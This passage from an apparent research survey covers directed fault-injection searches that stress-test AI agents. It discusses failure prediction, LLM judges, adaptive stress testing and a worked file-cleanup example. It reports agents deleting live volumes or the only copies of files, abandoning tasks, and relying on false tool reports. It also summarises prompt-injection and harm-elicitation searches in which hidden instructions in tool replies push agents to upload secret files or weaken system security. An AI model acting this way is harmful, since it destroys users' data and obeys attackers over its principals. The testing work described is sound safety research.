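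The same thing happened across about 80,000 coding runs, where a score based only on how often the agent had failed each task reached 0.945. Within a task, that score was 0.5 by definition. Predictors that read the run reached only about 0.50 to 0.55 within a task in the early steps, though in one set of runs this rose to 0.60 after ten turns. Outcomes were also harder to predict for stronger agents. Within-task results were 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

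These results count against pruning, which means stopping runs early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed budget and found that pruning would help only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. But knowing which tasks were hard was useful for dividing effort. With a budget of 2 million tokens, one method that used this knowledge solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the tasks were taken in turn.

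A fault search also has to choose between groups of runs, since each schedule can be run and mutated many times. Predicting which schedules are dangerous may therefore be enough to set their energy, even if nobody can predict which individual run will fail. Schedules should be compared on the same task, or the fuzzer may favour hard tasks instead of dangerous schedules.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report stronger early signals in *Doomed from the Start*. They found that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to predict failure from the first round. Their system for stopping runs saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check, while aiming to keep 90% of successful runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that these signals can reflect task difficulty, because their own classifiers averaged about 0.51 within a task.

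*Divergent Paths* (2026) found, across three benchmarks and three models, that a separate classifier for each task could distinguish successful runs from failed ones. This is encouraging for a fault search, which runs the same task many times and could train its own classifier. However, finding a difference between recorded runs is easier than predicting a run's outcome after a few steps.

A rare outcome also provides few examples. At a probability of 0.005, collecting 50 deletions takes about 10,000 ordinary runs, or 17 days at two and a half minutes each. Runs from splitting could provide more examples. The labels also need care, because the early steps of a failed run may have been reasonable. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore marks where a run went wrong as the first critical error that the agent never corrected.

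### The model's own confidence and probabilities

An agent can also report how confident it is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for a confidence score at every step as they worked on difficult research questions. At the final step, the score separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither this score nor any of the measures based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70.

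In a fault search, low confidence halfway through a run is weak evidence that the agent will give up, because agents change direction. In one run, an agent searched for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches. It then combined the clues about the headmaster's career and about a pupil who won a Nobel Prize, found the right person and finished at 95%. On one benchmark, 86.8% of runs had at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

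The probability of a particular action is a more specific signal. When an agent asks the user for permission to delete something, the tester can calculate how likely the model was to issue the delete call instead. This usually takes one pass of the model, but it requires token probabilities. Many commercial models don't provide these, so Li and colleagues used only models with public weights.

The probability of one exact command can be much lower than the probability that the agent deletes a folder, because several different commands can delete the same folder. The command's probability also depends on the text the model has already written. If the agent has just explained that it must not delete the volume, the delete call will look very unlikely, even if the agent often reaches the opposite conclusion in other runs.

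This signal works unusually well for abandoned tasks. If the agent has an explicit quit action, the tester can look up the probability of quitting at every step where the goal is unmet but attainable, and take the highest. A run in which the agent had a 30% chance of quitting at one step but went on to finish the task would then count as a near miss. The estimate would be less reliable for agents that explain their decision before acting, because the explanation may largely determine the action.

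### Asking a language model for a score

The easiest method to set up is to give a language model the trajectory and a description of the target, then ask how close the run came. This works with any agent and can use details no one thought to measure, such as the agent saying it will try another token next.

Language models can be good at judging what happened in a run. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 941 decisions that applied specific criteria to completed work. Estimating how close an agent came to doing something it never did is a different task, and it may have no correct answer for a human reviewer to give.

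Judges also vary in quality. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs of phone agents and found that none was best throughout. According to the paper, misjudging even 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents.

Some known weaknesses of judges would be especially harmful in a fault search. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests whether judges prefer longer runs regardless of quality and whether they overlook wrong values in tool calls. The calls that delete a test volume and the live one may differ only in such a value. A judge can also miss a fault that never appears in the text it reads. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines this problem by labelling whether each fault reaches the judge's input. A tester should therefore give the judge the log of effects along with the trajectory.

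Asking the judge more specific questions may help. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks a judge which subgoal each step is aimed at, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the agent makes progress on it or completes it. For a deletion, the tester could ask separately whether the agent found a token, identified the live volume and tried to delete it. The tester could then count the unmet preconditions without building a graph by hand. For an abandoned task, the judge could look for signs such as the agent dropping part of the goal, but the tester would have to check whether those signs come before the agent stops.

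### Testing an estimate

A useful estimate should pick out schedules whose mutated versions reach the target more often, which differs slightly from predicting what happens if the same schedule runs again. Suppose the agent in run 3 always asks before deleting and always accepts the answer "no". Continuing from the saved state would give a zero probability of reaching the target. But if one more fault could replace the answer with "yes", the schedule is very close to the target.

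The estimate can be tested directly:

```
1  collect 40 fault schedules for one task whose runs missed the target
2  score the runs
3  make 20 mutated versions of each schedule, whatever its score
4  run the agent once on each version
5  compare the 20 highest-scoring schedules with the 20 lowest-scoring
```

This takes 800 runs, or about 33 hours at two and a half minutes each. If the high-scoring half leads to 24 deletions in 400 runs (6%) and the low-scoring half to eight (2%), the estimate looks useful. Wen and colleagues didn't make this comparison for ordinary programs.

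The analysis should treat each schedule as one unit, because the 800 runs are not independent. If 18 of the 24 deletions came from one schedule, the result may reflect a single lucky choice of schedule. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly resample whole groups of runs for the same model and task.

The test should also compare the estimate with simple alternatives. Schedules with more faults may cause more damage, so an elaborate score has to do better than a count of the faults. The test should also use schedules that the tester did not use to train or adjust the estimate.

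The compute used for scoring also matters. If each schedule needs four full continuations before its 20 mutated runs, testing it takes 24 runs instead of 20, so the estimate has to raise the success rate by more than 20% to beat choosing schedules at random. Scoring with a language model takes much less compute, so even a modest improvement could be worthwhile.

If 0.5% of runs end in a deletion, 800 runs would produce only about four deletions, too few to compare estimates. The tester could instead count an earlier event, such as a delete request for the live volume, and run the full test only on the estimates that predict this event well. Abandoned tasks need a separate test, because a score that predicts destructive workarounds may be higher for persistent agents, which are the least likely to give up.

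## Running a directed fault search on an agent

A directed fault search works like a directed fuzzer, but it mutates fault schedules instead of input files. These are its steps, in order:

| Step | What the tester does | Status on agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes one task and one target outcome | Tested |
| 2 | Lists the permitted faults | Tested |
| 3 | Runs the agent without faults | Tested |
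| 4 | Explores different fault schedules | Tested with random faults |
| 5 | Scores how close each run came to the target | Tested in related searches |
| 6 | Gives more runs to the closest schedules | Tested in related searches |
| 7 | Mutates those schedules | Tested in related searches |
| 8 | Confirms the finds | Tested in parts |

The related searches are for harmful wordings of a request or for sensor failures that mislead a model at a single moment. Applying steps 5 to 7 to faults in a sequence of tool calls is a design based on those searches and on directed fuzzing.

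### Searches without direction

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults at random, giving each tool call a fixed chance of failing, and its oracle checks whether the final state meets the goal. In 1,280 runs on 20 short tasks, such as booking a flight, agents handled timeouts well but had more trouble with rate limits, where a tool rejects a request because it has received too many. Gupta reports that rate limits made agents abandon tasks instead of retrying, so a search for faults that cause agents to abandon tasks would naturally start with rate limits.

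The evidence for this is thin. The pass rates of 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits come from 80 runs each, so timeouts led to one failure and rate limits to five. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

Random fault injection rarely produces a specific combination of faults. At Gupta's medium setting, each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. With four equally likely fault types, a particular fault at each of two particular calls would occur about once in 520 runs.

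*VeriGrey* uses feedback to guide its search but does not measure distance to a target. It hides malicious instructions in a tool's reply and tries to make the agent carry them out, for example by uploading a secret file. It records which tools the agent calls and in what order, and keeps the instructions as a seed if the sequence is new. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, VeriGrey outperformed a blackbox baseline by 33% at finding such attacks, and turning off the feedback clearly reduced its success.

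A fault search could use the same feedback for exploration, because it needs no estimate of closeness. However, an agent's behavior varies even without faults, so some new sequences would arise by chance. The sequences also omit arguments, so deleting a test folder looks the same as deleting a live one.

### Searches toward a named harm

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that searches for a specific harm by changing the user's request instead of the environment. It starts with an ordinary computer task. A language model proposes a plausible harm and a small change of wording that might cause it. An agent then attempts the reworded task, and another model scores the run. If there was no harm, AutoElicit uses the result to rewrite the request, up to ten times. Separate judges reject rewrites that are unrealistic or openly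 ask for the harm. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited rights, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system.

With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent and GPT-5 rewriting the requests, AutoElicit reported harm for 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks. The researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original request. Across their experiments, 69% to 86% of the successes needed at least one rewrite, which they take as evidence that the feedback matters.

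Some of those successes may come just from trying again. If a request causes harm in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all be harmless, and a 65% chance that at least one of ten more will cause harm. Running the first reworded request ten times would separate the effect of the feedback from luck.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changes the environment. Its generator, AGNI, takes an assumption behind the agent's usual strategy and creates a task where it no longer holds. AGNI therefore targets a known weakness, whereas a directed fault search would target a chosen outcome.

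### A file-cleanup agent

Suppose an agent has to free space on a shared drive by moving old files to a backup drive. Without faults, it makes ten tool calls:

```
1   list the shared folder
2   read the list of files to keep
3   check the free space on the backup drive
4   copy the old files to the backup drive
5   list the files on the backup drive
6   delete the originals
7   empty the trash
8   list the shared folder again
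9   measure the free space
10  send a report
```

The target is the permanent loss of a file. The tester permits four types of fault: an error message, a timeout, a shortened reply, and a false success, where the tool reports success without doing anything. This gives 760 schedules with one or two faults:

```
single faults:             10 calls × 4 types = 40
pairs at different calls:  45 pairs of calls × 4 × 4 types = 720
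```

Suppose only one of these schedules can cause a loss, the one with a false success at call 4 and a timeout at call 5. The files never reach the backup drive, and the agent's check returns no answer. Half the time, the agent repeats the check and finds the problem. Otherwise, it deletes the only copies.

The tester has 200 runs and divides them like this:

| Runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 10 | No faults |
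| 40 | Each single fault once |
| 78 | Randomly chosen pairs |
| 72 | Pairs that include one of the closest single faults |

A good distance for this task is the number of safeguards that still prevent a loss, out of two: the backup copy and the agent's check of it. If the only fault is the false success at call 4, there is no copy, but the agent learns this from its check and stops, so the distance is 1. If the only fault is the timeout at call 5 and the agent deletes the originals without repeating the check, the copy still exists, so the distance is also 1. The other single faults leave both safeguards in place, so their distance is 2.

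Each of these two close faults pairs with 36 others (nine other calls times four types), which uses up the 72 runs. The dangerous pair appears in both sets, so the agent faces it twice and has a 75% chance of losing a file at least once. The random pairs raise this slightly, to 76%. If the agent had repeated the check after the timeout, only the copy fault would look close. The tester could then try each of that fault's 36 pairs twice, with the same chance of success.

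A random search with the same budget could try a different schedule in each of its 190 faulted runs. That would cover a quarter of the 760 schedules, so its chance of causing a loss would be 12.5%.

### How a misleading distance wastes the budget

Now suppose the tester measures how close each run came to deleting the originals, the step that makes the loss permanent. Deletion is also part of the task, so almost every harmless run gets a distance of zero. The run with the failed copy stops before the deletion and ranks near the bottom.

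Counting unmet preconditions has the same problem. A fault-free run deletes the originals and empties the trash, so it meets every precondition for a loss except having no backup. It therefore looks closer to a loss than the run in which the backup failed and the agent stopped.

With either measure, the directed search could easily use all 72 runs on pairs of harmless faults, such as a timeout at call 9 and an error at call 10, and miss the dangerous pair. It could then find that pair only among its 78 random pairs, with a chance of about 5%, less than half that of the random search. Without those random pairs, the chance would be zero. AFLGo's annealing schedule protects against the same problem by giving distance little influence at first.

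### Slow runs that vary

AFLGo can run 200 inputs in a fraction of a second. A single agent run takes anywhere from seconds to hours. Iannillo and colleagues' runs took two and a half minutes each, and at that rate 200 runs would take more than eight hours one after another. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't lower the cost. Gupta's 480 runs with GPT-4o cost $9.77 for tasks that needed only a few tool calls each.

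Slow runs limit how many faults a schedule can contain. At two and a half minutes per run, trying each of the cleanup task's 7,680 three-fault schedules once would take about 13 days. But slow runs also make an elaborate score practical. Ten seconds of scoring would be far too slow for AFLGo but adds only 7% to each run here.

Variation between runs also makes faults harder to find. If the dangerous pair caused a loss in 10% of runs instead of 50%, the directed search would have about a 20% chance of finding it, and the random search 2.5%. A fuzzer for ordinary programs can usually discard an input after one run, but a single harmless agent run is weak evidence that a schedule is safe.

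Restarting from saved states could reduce the computation needed. In the cleanup task, every schedule with its first fault at call 4 or later could start from the same saved state. *Sherlock* (2025) injects a fault at one step of a workflow, reruns only the later steps, and measures how much the final accuracy changes. It uses the average change to decide which steps most need a check, but a tester could also use that average to decide where to inject faults.

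*AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents' sensitivity depended more on where information was altered than on how it was altered. This suggests moving a fault to different calls before trying other types of fault at the same call. But *AgentPerturb* tested each kind of change separately, so its results may not hold for combinations.

Small mutations also make it easier to tell what caused a difference between two runs. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) presents U-Fuzz, which changes either an agent's memory or the user's question, but never both at once. Changes can still build up because U-Fuzz can reuse a changed version as a seed. A fault search could likewise add, remove, move or replace one fault at a time.

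### Adaptive stress testing

A search that considers only closeness may find failures that would almost never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, and receives these rewards:

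```
at each step:                     log of the disturbance's probability
at the end, if there is a failure: a fixed bonus
at the end, if there is none:      minus the distance from failure
```

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm favours disturbances that are likely to occur together. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so finding some way to cause a crash isn't very informative. Similarly, a tester can make any agent fail by breaking enough of its tools.

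Suppose timeouts affect one tool call in 100 and false successes one in 10,000. Calls without a fault add almost nothing to the total, so two schedules would have these scores before the bonus:

```
false success and timeout:  −9.2 − 4.6 = −13.8
two timeouts:               −4.6 − 4.6 = −9.2
```

If both schedules caused a loss, the two timeouts would score higher because they are 100 times as likely. The bonus has to be large, or the search will select only fault-free runs. A fault-free cleanup run with two safeguards left scores −2, while the first schedule scores −13.8 without the bonus. With a bonus of 100, a loss from the first schedule scores 86.2.

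To choose disturbances, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of disturbances, and the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of:

```
average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N: runs that reached this point in the tree
n: runs that then took this branch
c: a constant that sets how much to explore
```

Suppose one branch has an average reward of 10 after 40 runs and another has 8 after four runs. With c = 5, their values are 11.5 and 12.9, so the next run goes to the less explored branch. AFLGo's annealing schedule reduces exploration as time passes, while this formula reduces it separately for each branch as that branch's runs accumulate. The formula seems better suited to a budget of 200 runs.

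Lee and colleagues return to an earlier point in a simulation by replaying its random seeds. Replaying seeds usually won't work for an agent on a commercial model. Kraishan, for example, could not seed the models' sampling, so repeated runs were independent. Adapting the method to agents would require saved states or repeated runs.

They also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for disturbances that make only one fail. A developer could use it to find faults that a new agent handles worse than the old one. It also suits abandoned tasks, because the second system could provide the reference run that meets the goal under the same faults.

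### Stress tests of language models

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car. They froze the traffic at one moment and changed the description given to the model, for example by hiding the other cars' speeds, adding sensor noise or reordering the details. This gave 240 possible settings. For each setting they tried, they asked the model for five decisions and scored how much the decisions differed or how badly they would turn out. The score did not yet account for how likely each sensor failure was.

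Testing all 240 settings for 20 traffic scenes takes 24,000 model responses and can cost more than $100, so the researchers also ran two kinds of smaller search that covered about 60 settings per scene. They conclude that the smaller searches were efficient, but their results don't show that directing the search helped. In the runs guided by one measure of disagreement, the full search found an average of 105 settings in which the model gave at least three different decisions, while both kinds of smaller search found 26. Sixty settings chosen at random would also include about 26 of these.

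Guidance may still have found more extreme cases, which this count would not show. The models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and made single decisions instead of carrying out a long task.

### How a find can be false

A loss during a faulted run doesn't prove that the faults caused it. Suppose the cleanup agent loses a file in 1% of runs even without faults. Ten fault-free runs would show no loss 90% of the time, but 190 faulted runs would produce at least one loss by chance 85% of the time. A search that keeps every loss will therefore keep some that its faults didn't cause.

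Kraishan's experiment has the same difficulty, since fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% to 84.4% depending on the model. Runs with timeouts matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, so timeouts added few differences. Comparing them with a single fault-free run would wrongly attribute the roughly 40% that differed entirely to timeouts. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

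Some scheduled faults never take effect. Kraishan's missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, because each depended on the agent calling a particular tool. If a schedule contained one of each and the two were independent, both would take effect in about half of the runs. The tester therefore has to record which faults the agent met. Discarding the runs in which a fault didn't take effect doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent's own choices determine which runs remain.

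Even when a fault takes effect, the agent may never see evidence of it. In the study by He and colleagues, 1,189 of 1,191 faults took effect. In the main comparison, agents relied on a false report of a changed flight reservation in 101 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before using the false report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only the first 17 runs show an agent relying on a false report despite having seen evidence against it. The others still show that the fault can spread through the agent's work, but suggest a different remedy, such as requiring the agent to reread the reservation after each change.

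Small details can affect whether the evidence arrives in time. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero. The timing category also varied between repeats with the same model and fault, in 11 of 89 groups of runs.

To give the agent a fair chance, He and colleagues accept a fault only if some permitted sequence of actions would reveal it before the agent uses the false information. The dangerous pair in the cleanup example passes this test because repeating the check at call 5 would show that the backup is missing. If the tester also let the tool return a false list of backup files every time, the agent might have no way to detect the problem. The file would still be lost, but the loss would show a weakness in the tools more than in the agent.

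Automated judges can create false finds too. One judge in the same study was given a description of each fault and what would contradict it. Of the 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, the judge wrongly reported reliance in 16. It made this mistake in only five of 32 fault-free runs, so testing it on fault-free runs alone would have made it look much more reliable.

AutoElicit had a similar problem. Its automatic evaluator reported 28 successes in 30 especially severe cases with Claude 4.5 Opus, but people confirmed only 17. For the cleanup agent, the oracle should check the drives directly, and the language model should score only near misses.

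### Confirming a find

The tester should first repeat the schedule in fresh runs, without counting the run that found the loss. A simple test compares 20 runs that use the schedule with 20 fault-free controls, all with the same model, starting state and step limit. Suppose five faulted runs lose a file and no control does. If the faults made no difference, all five losses would occur in the faulted runs only about 2% of the time. A tester who checks many schedules this way needs a stricter threshold, because some will pass by chance.

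Twenty runs are enough for the dangerous pair, which would cause about ten losses. They are too few for a schedule that causes a loss 20% of the time, because only 37% of 20-run tests would reach five losses. For comparison, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task, but it injects faults into the model's weights and chooses a new fault for each faulted run.

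Another 20 runs with each fault alone would show whether both are needed to cause the loss. For an abandoned task, the tester also needs a reference run to show that the goal could still be reached.

The faults should be exactly repeatable, even though the agent's behavior is not. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates faults from fixed random seeds and uses the same seeds for the methods it compares. A tester could use a similar setup to give two versions of an agent the same faults.

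These checks confirm a schedule but don't show that direction helped to find it. To test that, the tester has to compare the directed search with random search over the same permitted faults, using equal resources for each, including those spent on scoring and on training any predictor. One search of each kind isn't enough, because either could succeed by chance. Twenty of each, with 200 runs per search, would take 8,000 runs, or about two weeks at two and a half minutes per run. The tester can compare the results using survival analysis, which can include searches that find nothing.

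A first comparison could use fewer resources if the tester planted a dangerous schedule in the task. This comparison would show whether the search can follow its score to a target, but a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

### Training on the faults

Developers could use confirmed schedules to train the agent. Most of the evidence that training on tool faults helps comes from faults that researchers chose in advance. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which injects errors from an existing list of failure types and trains agents to recover from them. The recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. *When Successful Strategies Fail* also uses its generated environments to train agents to adapt.

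*Adaptive Distraction* is closer to training on the results of a search, though it uses questions instead of agent tasks. A tree search, guided by the model's behaviour, adds distracting text without changing the question or its answer. The distractions reduced the performance of mainstream models by more than 45% on average. Changing the prompt helped little, but further training made the models significantly more robust. One of the training methods was direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

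Kraishan also found that prompting two related models to check every tool result changed their fault detection rates by only 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and neither change was statistically significant.

Training on a few schedules could teach the agent to recognise those schedules without making it more careful in general. The cleanup agent might learn to repeat the check after a timeout at call 5 but still delete files after an error message there. The tester should therefore keep some tasks and whole fault types out of the training and use them only for the final test. That test should include fault-free runs and a search for abandoned tasks, in case the agent has become too cautious to finish its work. The tester should also run a new directed search on the trained agent, since rerunning the old schedules only checks for failures already found.
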